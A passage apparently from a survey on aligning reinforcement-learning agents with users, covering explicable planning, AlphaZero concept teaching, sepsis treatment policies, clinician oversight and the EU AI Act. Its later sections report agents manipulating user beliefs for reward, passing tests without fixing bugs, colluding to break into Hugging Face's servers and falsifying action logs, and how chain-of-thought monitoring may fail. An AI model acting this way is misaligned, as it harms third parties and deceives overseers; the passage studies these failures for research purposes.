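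Chakraborti and colleagues tested their method on standard planning problems by deleting parts of the user's model at random. Where the models differed by ten facts, explaining one to three was enough to justify the plan. In a logistics domain with five differences, the agent had to explain four or all five. The search took nearly two hours on the hardest problems. The tests involved no people. The method assumes that users accept each fact and reason as well as the agent does. Participants in the sleet study knew about the weather and still expected normal braking, which gives reason to doubt that assumption. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) adds that several explanations can tie for smallest, and that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory.

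Explaining and conforming can be combined. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, choose the plan and explanation with the lowest value of

(number of facts explained) + α · (extra cost of the plan to the agent),

provided that the plan is the best one in the user's updated model. Suppose the hospital cart counts cost in minutes and its delivery sensor works. Route 3 needs no explanation but takes a minute longer than Route 2, so it scores α. Route 2 scores 1, for telling the nurse that the ward is open. The cart therefore explains if α is above 1 and quietly takes the longer route if it is below. A rover on Mars with little bandwidth might need a low α. The formula counts facts without considering how hard they are to take in, so a designer would have to adjust it for a nurse in the middle of an emergency.

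Unlike acting without warning, explaining also lets the user catch the agent's mistakes. All these methods treat the agent's model as correct, but it may be out of date. If the ward was locked an hour ago, a nurse who hears "I'm going through the ward because it's open" can correct the cart. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a user may respond to an explanation by negotiating a change to the robot's model.

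### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero

A superhuman agent may choose an action for reasons its user has no concepts for, and such reasons are harder to pass on than a single fact about a door. AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal representations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that people don't have, and tried to teach them to people.

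They represent a concept as a direction v in the network's internal activity. AlphaZero looks ahead through many possible lines of play, so they compare the line it chose with a worse one from the same position. If z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's activations at the same depth in the two lines, they look for the simplest v such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every depth. ("Simplest" means the smallest sum of absolute values, which sets most entries to zero.) The result is a property that AlphaZero's plan has more of than the alternative. Positions in which the same v separates good plans from bad ones serve as examples of the concept.

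Most directions found this way are not useful. Schut and colleagues took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right moves in a concept's example positions, trained it on some of those positions, and checked whether it improved on the others. They discarded 97.6% of the directions after this test, then 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them as well as patterns from AlphaZero's games did.

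Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts. They first solved four puzzles per concept, then saw AlphaZero's lines for those puzzles, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
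| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, since results this mixed, with this average, imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. The gain is probably real, but less certain than the reported error implies.

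It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have primed the players to look for strange moves. A control group that studied AlphaZero's lines for unrelated concepts would have helped to settle this. A puzzle also counted as solved only if the answer matched AlphaZero's move, so the test measured agreement with AlphaZero. That is a reasonable measure of skill in chess, where AlphaZero is much stronger than the players, but a driver who comes to agree with a self-driving car has not necessarily learned anything true.

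The study suggests that a user's present concepts need not limit what an agent may do. In one position, most players would attack the enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps its advantage. An agent built to meet users' expectations would be pushed toward the rook move. If it could teach users the better plan, it might not have to choose between playing well and being understood.

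This approach is still far from the readable policies built from named concepts. Schut and colleagues admit that they can't say exactly what two example positions for the same concept have in common. A grandmaster may use such a concept, but nobody could write it as a test in a decision tree. The pupils were also among the best players in the world and had hours to work on a few dozen puzzles.

### Users who prune the wrong thing, or mean harm

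A player who could edit AlphaZero might well delete whatever leads it to retreat its queen. Something similar happened on a small scale when the designers of the concept-based *Boxing* agent pruned the fighters' speed and previous positions, and the agent's score fell.

An agent given such an instruction has the same four options as the car. It could obey and box badly. It could work out the speed from other inputs, which would win more fights but defeat the purpose of letting a user edit it. A better option would be to train both versions and show the user the difference before making the change permanent. But removing a shortcut can also lower the training score, so the user would need to compare the two versions in altered games as well.

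Delfosse and colleagues concede that a malicious user could also exploit an agent that is easy to correct. Explicable policy search has a similar weakness, because users can lie about what they expect. In the two-option example with λ = 2, a user who pretended to expect braking 99.9% of the time would raise the car's rate of braking from 74% to 99.7%. Fixed safety limits are a better defence than a weight if the user can't change them. Gong and Zhang argue for keeping the designer's reward even if the user's could be estimated perfectly, though their reason is human error rather than malice. They also mention that someone could use their approach to make agents ignore people's preferences.

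Knowing more about the user's beliefs does not help when the user's aim is the problem. A cart that perfectly understood a thief would be better at helping the thief steal. In such cases the agent should refuse, which requires a standard that comes from someone other than the user.

### Informing or manipulating

An agent that can change beliefs might also use this ability to win approval. Tsoi, Hsiung and colleagues (2026), in *Coadaptive Value Alignment*, propose agents that influence people's perceptions on purpose. In their model the state has two parts, the state of the task, e, and the person's internal state, p, which includes trust, expectations and comfort. The agent cannot observe p directly and estimates it from cues such as posture or spoken feedback. It has two rewards,

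⟨r_task(e, a), r_sat(e, p, a)⟩,

one for progress on the task and one for the person's satisfaction. A robot might slow down to rebuild a user's trust, for example, or try to exceed low expectations in order to create a pleasant surprise.

Because the agent's actions change p, it can affect its own reward by changing the person. Tsoi and colleagues call this problem "influential inseparability", meaning that an agent that can influence someone for the better can use the same mechanism to influence them for the worse. For example, an agent rewarded for pleasant surprises could get more reward by first lowering the person's expectations.

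They reply that agents influence people anyway, and that designers can restrain only what they model. This is a good argument for including p in the state, but not for rewarding satisfaction. A designer could model trust in order to keep it accurate, and reward the agent only for the task. The safeguards they suggest, which nobody has yet built, include a limit on how fast an agent may change someone's trust. Such a limit would allow slow manipulation and could prevent a robot from promptly revealing a serious fault.

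Their evidence is also preliminary. Students steered a four-legged robot competently or incompetently, as instructed, while others watched without knowing the instruction. The observers' ratings of competence correlated with the instruction at 0.69. This shows that people notice how well a robot moves, but the study did not test whether an agent can plan how it influences them or whether they would benefit.

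A true explanation can still mislead, so truth alone doesn't separate informing from manipulating. Chakraborti and colleagues require every explanation to agree with the agent's own model, and warn that without this rule an agent could deceive people with explanations it knows to be false. But even under this rule, the cart could seek approval for Route 3 by telling the nurse that the private corridor takes two minutes longer and leaving out the open consulting room. A search for the smallest set of facts that makes a plan look right need not include any that make it look wrong.

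A stricter test is whether the user would still approve after learning everything relevant that the agent knows. The explanation in the last row of the Fetch table passes this test, but the cart's remark about the corridor fails it. In Chakraborti and colleagues' setting, the robot's plan always passes because the user and robot share a goal and the plan is the best way to reach it. That guarantee no longer holds when the agent also earns reward for approval, or when its goal leaves out something the user values.

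Even this test assumes that the user's values don't change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, lists harm to people's values from dealing with autonomous agents among the field's main concerns. If months of working with the cart had made the nurse care less about privacy, the nurse might approve of Route 3 even with full knowledge of the consulting room. Detecting this kind of influence would require comparing the nurse's judgement with an earlier one, or with that of a colleague who had never worked with the cart.

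## Human oversight in medical treatment and driving

A cart that surprises its nurse usually delays her or him by a few minutes, but an agent that sets drug doses or steers a car can kill someone, and the people at risk rarely had a say in its design. The case for aligning agents with a user's understanding is strongest here, but it combines four claims: that people who understand the agent they supervise can foresee its failures, correct its mistakes in time, fairly take responsibility for what it does, and justify its decisions to the people affected. Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true without the others. For example, a doctor may be able to reject a dose that looks wrong without being able to predict when the agent will next choose a bad one.

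Much of the evidence comes from the treatment of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Too much or too little of either can be fatal, and nobody knows how to find the best dose for each patient.

### Learning a policy from hospital records

An agent can't learn by trying out doses on patients, so researchers train it on records of what doctors did. In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues described the best-known example, the AI Clinician, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They divided the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients into four-hour periods and described each period by 48 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results. As *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023)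 explains, a clustering algorithm then sorted the periods into 750 states, and the doses of the two treatments formed 25 actions.

The records show how often each action in each state led to each other state. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died. An algorithm called policy iteration calculates the value of every action, switches each state to its best action, and repeats until the chosen actions stop changing.

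The researchers also had to evaluate the policy without treating anyone. They used importance sampling, which gives each recorded patient a weight of

w = [π(a₁ | s₁) / π_D(a₁ | s₁)] · [π(a₂ | s₂) / π_D(a₂ | s₂)] · …,

where π is the new policy and π_D is the doctors' usual practice. A patient counts for a lot if the doctors happened to do what the policy would have done, and for little otherwise. On records from other hospitals, the weighted return was about 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors.

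Such figures can depend on very few patients. Each patient's record covers up to 72 hours, or 18 decisions. If doctors agreed with a policy on 80% of decisions, independently each time, they would have matched it on every decision for only 1.8% of the patients with 18 decisions. Those patients may also have been easier to treat. For example, doctors are more likely to agree with the policy about a patient who clearly needs no vasopressor, and such a patient is also more likely to survive.

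### Why a rare treatment can look best

Patients want to survive, but survival is a difficult reward for an agent to learn from. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes it as a widely used baseline that gives no feedback until the end, so the agent must work out which of many decisions mattered. Designers can instead reward every improvement in a severity score, but according to *medR* (2026) this favours short-term stabilisation over long-term survival.

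Survival rewards can also make dangerous treatments look good. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (Park, Sivaraman and Perer, 2024) summarises an explanation from Jeter and colleagues (2019). Among the sickest patients, common treatments have consistently low returns because many of them die. Rare treatments have too few records for a reliable estimate, so some look excellent by chance.

Suppose 60% of the patients in one state die whatever the doctors do. The usual treatment, with hundreds of records, has an average reward of −20. A treatment with only five records averages 60 if four of the patients happen to survive, and the chance of a result at least that good is 9%. If doctors tried ten such treatments in this state, there would be a 60% chance that at least one looked that good, and the policy would then recommend the one with the highest average.

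Doctors also know things that the records leave out. A doctor might give no vasopressor to a patient with a low blood pressure reading because the patient is alert and recovering. The records show the low reading and the patient's survival but not the doctor's reason, so withholding the drug appears to save lives. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that patients lose some water in ways that no instrument records, so the AI Clinician could recommend more fluid for someone a clinician can see is already waterlogged. The system also does not use the patient's earlier states, so it might suggest sudden dose changes that doctors would avoid.

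The system's designers defended it in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They called it a proof of concept and said they had limited it to decisions that doctors made relatively often. More than two thirds of its suggestions were actions that doctors had taken at least 5% of the time. But up to a third were rarer, and 5% of a small group may be only a few patients.

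A more basic problem is that the records may not show how treatment affects patients. Park and colleagues trained models on data from 33,779 patients to predict how severe their illness would be up to 18 hours later. The models did about as well without information on treatments as with it. The models may have failed to use this information, or doctors may vary their treatment too little for its effects to show, in which case better algorithms will not help much.

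### When to start vasopressin

Later research has addressed narrower questions. Patients in septic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low, usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may then add vasopressin. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) developed a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. They trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

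| | Doctors | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time after shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |

When treatment matched the policy, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). A fixed rule of starting vasopressin two hours after shock began showed no benefit, so earlier treatment alone does not explain the result.

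A doctor should still ask what the policy learned to maximize. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) note in *ABC'S of AI* that death carries a penalty of 20 and a reduction in norepinephrine earns a reward of 1. Twenty hourly reductions would therefore offset the penalty for a death, before discounting. Vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so a policy could earn reward by starting vasopressin whether or not doing so saves lives. The reward mixes means with ends, but this doesn't explain the 19%, because the researchers calculated that figure from actual deaths.

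The more serious problem with the 19% figure is that the doctors who followed the rule may have differed in other ways. The records did not include the source of infection or how quickly doctors controlled it. An unrecorded factor that raised both agreement with the policy and survival by about 46% could explain the whole association. The result also disappeared when the researchers weighted the parts of the reward equally or used two-hour steps.

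Murray and colleagues consider the benefit larger than expected, since randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the benefit is expressed as an odds ratio and the trial result as a relative risk. If the odds ratio applied to a whole hospital stay with a 40% risk of death, it would reduce that risk to 35%, a relative risk of 0.88, which is just inside the interval.

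Only a trial can settle whether a learned policy for starting vasopressin is better than clinicians' decisions. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Another reason for caution is that, according to *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, observational studies disagreed about whether starting vasopressors before finishing fluids saves lives, and two large randomised trials found that it does not. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes a randomised comparison in 13 hospitals between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors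 is low and starting it when that dose is four times as high. The trial will test earlier treatment but not the learned policy.

### Can doctors correct bad advice?

In all these systems a doctor would make the final decision, so it matters whether doctors notice bad advice. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), using a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each of 38 intensive-care doctors examined six patients and chose doses for each one before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves and made two of the six dangerous by suggesting extreme doses. They also asked the doctors whether they would stop a machine from carrying out each recommendation.

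The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Counting doctors who asked for a second opinion raises the first figure to 92%. When the nurse argued for an unsafe recommendation, only two doctors gave in, both junior. This is good evidence that doctors can correct gross errors, though about one in six unsafe recommendations would still have gone ahead without further intervention. Less extreme errors would probably be harder to catch.

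The false alarms matter more when dangerous advice is rare. If one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and the same percentages held, doctors would stop about 35 safe recommendations for each unsafe one. Stopping safe recommendations need not harm anyone if the doctor's own choice is as good, but it would cancel much of the benefit of a policy that was better than doctors. Festor and colleagues describe a related problem, the "mysterious oracle dilemma", in which advice that improves on current practice will look wrong to people who follow current practice.

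Doctors can also use advice in more useful ways than accepting or rejecting it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US physicians up to six difficult cases each. The advice came from a program that finds similar past patients and compares their death rates. The program did not use reinforcement learning, but the records and treatments were of the same kind. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment.

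| Advice | Doctors chose a best-rated treatment | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself. They often followed only part of a poor recommendation, for example by accepting the fluids but changing the vasopressor, and ended up with a better plan. They also did better than doctors without advice, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077). They adopted the recommended plan about as readily when it was poor as when it was good, so some over-reliance remained.

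### Do explanations help?

Every recommendation in the simulated ward came with four explanations, so that experiment can't show whether doctors would have done worse without them. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) made that comparison directly. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each prescribed for 16 patients. Depending on the patient, a doctor saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, the AI Clinician's suggestion, or that suggestion with a list of the measurements that had influenced it most.

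The suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85 ml. Vasopressor doses shifted by the same amount in both cases. The explanation therefore did not make the suggestion more persuasive. A good explanation should help a supervisor follow good advice more and bad advice less, but the experiment did not classify the advice as good or bad. Some doctors remarked that the measurements listed in the explanation made no physiological sense. If those measurements had driven the suggestion, the explanation was useful because it gave the doctors a reason to doubt the suggestion.

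*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the doctors in the simulated ward had looked. The doctors glanced at the screen 37% more when the advice was unsafe. They also glanced at the explanations about 25% more, an average of 94 times against 75, but this could be chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they had too few participants to detect such a difference. The study therefore can't establish that doctors ignore explanations when they most need them. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not look at them more, which is a reason to distrust questionnaires.

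Results from games are more encouraging. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) divided 124 people into four groups to watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw maps of what the agent was attending to, one saw bars showing the types of reward it expected, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group that saw both understood the agent significantly better than the group that saw neither. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues (2020) found that cause-and-effect explanations helped people predict an agent's actions in *StarCraft II*. State2Explanation, by contrast, improved people's own play.

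Without an explanation, people make assumptions about an agent's goals. Hilpert, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Can you see how I learn?*, showed nine people videos of an agent learning to cross a frozen lake. Some inferred that it was trying to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward did not include safety. In a second study, 34 people watched two simulated robots learn. Their estimates of how much the robots had learned closely matched actual progress, but some participants again thought a robot was trying to be safe. Someone can therefore judge an agent's skill correctly and still be wrong about what it will do when safety and reward conflict.

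### Seconds instead of minutes

In the simulated ward, doctors had several minutes for each patient, but a passenger in a car may have only seconds to act. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres a second, so it covers 56 metres while a passenger takes two seconds to notice a problem and react. In an emergency, authority to correct the car helps little unless the passenger already understands what it is about to do.

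Human oversight can even make things worse. In Gong and Zhang's sleet experiment, where most people trusted the brakes, a passenger with a brake pedal would probably have stopped the car from steering out of danger. But the experiment recorded only how people rated each car. Participants didn't predict the next manoeuvre or have the chance to take over, so the results show a mismatch but don't measure how well people could supervise the car.

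A self-driving car can warn its passengers, but it can't explain itself to every other driver. Other drivers can only rely on their expectations of how cars behave, so the car may have to behave predictably for their sake even when its passengers would accept something more efficient. Those expectations can also change, since people in the driving preference study became more cautious after watching a car crash.

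### Taking responsibility and giving reasons

It may be unfair to blame even a supervisor who can correct the agent. Habli and colleagues start from two traditional conditions for moral responsibility: control over an action and sufficient understanding of it. A doctor who accepts the AI Clinician's advice controls the final prescription but not how the system interpreted the patient's data, and may be unable to find out how it did so.

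The advice adds little if doctors work out the right treatment themselves every time, but if they accept it blindly, they lose both control and understanding. The physicians who turned weak recommendations into better plans suggest a way to avoid both problems, because they used the advice as a reason to think again. But they took a median of 106 seconds per case in a quiet online study, and doctors on a busy ward may not have that much time.

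Habli and colleagues conclude that developers and safety engineers should share the responsibility. This seems right, particularly for a reward that lets small improvements outweigh a death, since no doctor at the bedside chose those numbers. A readable policy would give the doctor more of the understanding that responsibility requires, but it would not give the doctor control if there is no time to act.

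Patients may also reasonably ask why a doctor followed a machine's advice. For the AI Clinician, the true answer is that patients in the same cluster survived more often when given similar doses. This reason is limited, but a patient can dispute it by pointing out a relevant difference, such as a heart condition. "Your lactate level was important" is much less useful because it doesn't connect the measurement to the treatment. As with the cart's private route, the patient and the doctor need the reason that shaped the decision, but not every calculation behind it.

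### Testing instead of understanding

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understood. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, careful testing of accuracy should matter more than explanations. On this view, choosing a weaker policy because doctors can understand it means that more patients die.

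How much harm reaches patients depends on how often a policy gives dangerous advice and what share of that advice its supervisors miss. If an opaque policy gives dangerous advice 2% of the time and doctors miss 17% of those cases, as in the simulated ward, harmful advice gets through 0.34% of the time. With a readable policy that gives dangerous advice 5% of the time, doctors would have to miss fewer than 7% of those cases for less harmful advice to get through. The experiments so far give no evidence that explanations reduce misses by that much, though none tested a policy as readable as a short decision tree.

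Experts can also make an opaque policy safer without reading it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazardous choices, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated. In 984,269 recorded situations, doctors had made one of these choices 21,489 times, and the original AI Clinician would have done so 20,079 times. Retraining it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous choice reduced this to 18,929, which is 12% below the doctors' figure but still many. A fixed rule blocking the four choices would have removed them all, but it would also have blocked them for the occasional patient who needed one.

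The experts already knew to look for those hazards. Average test results can also hide failures. Across 6,928 patients, Sivaraman and colleagues estimated that their program's recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions. That advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the patients for whom doctors most want help.

Showing that a failure is rare takes an enormous amount of testing. If a car causes a death with probability p per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−pn), which falls below 5% when n reaches 3/p. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than they are. A substantial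 change to the software or the roads weakens this evidence, and the designers may need to collect it again.

Understanding a policy is therefore most useful for finding faults that tests would take too long to reveal. It can help people choose which patients or roads to test the policy on, as reading the *Pong* agent's decision tree suggested hiding the opponent. It is a poor substitute for a trial, because a policy may not save lives even if a doctor finds the reasons for it sensible.

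### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight of systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, watch for unexpected behaviour, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

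These duties match the claims about foreseeing and correcting failures. They don't require a readable policy, so a provider could try to meet them with an opaque system that has good documentation and an override. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a narrower right to an explanation, which applies only to uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Recommending a treatment is not one of them.

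The Act as adopted in 2024 treats medical software as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs certification by an outside body. Article 2 leaves cars to the EU's vehicle legislation, and Article 14 does not apply to them directly, although lawmakers must take its requirements into account when they write new vehicle rules.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

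## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

Someone who oversees a sepsis policy must infer the reasons for its decisions from measurements and survival rates. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, looks easier to oversee because it can write out reasons in the user's language. Companies now train such models by reinforcement learning and use them as agents that write software or test computer security. This training usually rewards the result, regardless of the reasons the agent gives.

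### Passing the check

The same decision process describes both a language-model agent and a game-playing one. The state is all the text so far, including the instructions and the output of any tools the agent has used. Each action adds the next token, a word or part of one, and some strings of tokens are commands that a computer carries out.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the usual training method. Developers first train the model to imitate long worked examples of reasoning, then apply reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each result. The program compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and runs tests for a coding task. If the agent gets 1 for passing and 0 for failing, the specified reward measures only whether the result passed the check.

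In one common method, the model makes several attempts at a task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose two of eight attempts pass and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25, so training makes every token in the two passing attempts more likely, with a weight of 0.75, and every token in the other six less likely, with a weight of 0.25. If one passing attempt solved the problem and the other only produced output that passes the tests, training reinforces both equally. It also reinforces the reasoning in both attempts, although nobody checked it.

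Automatic checks avoid the errors that people's beliefs about an agent introduce into comparisons. But many real tasks have no such check, and goal misgeneralisation is still possible with one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built a deliberately artificial case by teaching a small language model to imitate two characters about equally often. "Alice" answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, and "Bob" does the reverse. When the researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled A, the model behaved like Alice every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A but fell from 40% to zero on B, although the questions were otherwise identical, so a developer who measured only A would have missed the failure.

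### What maintainers would accept

In software projects, researchers can compare an automatic check directly with the people it stands in for, the maintainers who decide which changes to accept, or "merge". SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, consists of 500 real issues from open-source projects. Its automatic grader counts a proposed change, or patch, as correct if it passes a set of tests.

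METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 patches by five language models. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human-written patches, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, an acceptance rate of 34% becomes 50%.

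On average, the adjusted acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the test pass rate, and the unadjusted rate was 35 points below it. These figures imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of issues and that the maintainers would have merged a patch on 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR summarizes the result by saying that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches. By these averages, the share is closer to two fifths with the adjustment and three fifths without it.

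Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Others broke unrelated code or did not fix the issue, despite passing the tests. A patch can fail the intended task by leaving the bug in place, or it can fix the bug in a way the maintainers would never accept and so fail their expectations. The mix of faults varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not solve the problem. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality.

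The study does not show that reinforcement learning caused the gap, because METR did not compare training methods. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, so the gap may be different for current models. The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. Test results improved by 9.6 points a year more than acceptance did, but among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

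### Breaking in to learn about the score

In July 2026, a gap between what evaluators scored and what they wanted contributed to AI agents breaking into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running the agents through a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the exploit worked.

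METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) traces the attack to tasks that were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness could not be exploited. Agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another communicated, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. Many were already confident that their task had no legitimate solution.

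The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right flags. They believed the scorer would also read the record of their work and disqualify anyone who had not used the intended weakness, so they did not rely on those flags. OpenAI had not built that check, and the flags alone would have earned a passing score. The agents therefore attacked another company partly because of a false belief about the people evaluating them.

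They ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers. When Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, they still had no general way to fool the scorer.

An extreme pursuit of high scores may explain some of this behaviour, but not all of it. Some agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and METR describes a general inclination to help "peers". METR did not investigate how training produced this behaviour. The investigators also had no access to the main model, which OpenAI had not released, and they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The incident is therefore strong evidence of what these agents did, but weaker evidence that rewarding automatic checks taught them to do it.

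The agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Unlike the *Pong* agent, which had no idea what its user expected, they had a fairly good idea of what their users expected. Even so, over 90% of those that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours beforehand joined in. An agent can evidently have an accurate model of its users' expectations without acting on it.

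### Written reasoning and concept bottlenecks

METR could describe the agents' motives largely because the agents had written them down in their chains of thought, the text a model produces for itself before it acts or answers. Many agents wanted to make the record of their actions look legitimate, and about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified entries, though as far as METR could see these were all small tests. Yet the agents showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought, which were in this respect more trustworthy than the record of actions. METR is unsure why, but one possibility it suggests is that OpenAI tries not to train on this text, so the agents may never have learned to worry about a scorer reading it.

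A chain of thought resembles a concept bottleneck in that a person can read both. The difference is in what the decision can depend on. In the concept-based *Pong* agent, the named concepts are the only route from the screen to the action. A language model that receives instructions x first writes reasoning c and then an answer y, drawn from

p(y | x, c).

The agent's answer y depends on its written reasoning c, but also directly on the instructions x. The reasoning would be a true bottleneck only if p(y | x, c) = p(y | c), meaning that x could affect y only through c. Ordinary training does not enforce this. A coding agent could write that it chose a patch for its simplicity when it actually chose the patch because a phrase in the instructions hinted at the tests.

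A model's written reasoning can mislead a reader even when the model needs it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) distinguishes why a model gave an answer from the steps it took to get there. A maintainer might follow every step an agent took to write a patch and still not learn why it chose that patch over a cleaner one.

Written reasoning is still useful for detecting misbehaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that reading it works better than watching actions alone in practical settings, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more. It also finds that current models can generally, but not perfectly, be monitored this way.

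Whether this will last depends on how developers build and train later models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) follows two warning signs through the stages of training: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Better initial training on text and some changes to the network's design let a model do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can give it more control over its reasoning. OpenAI concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

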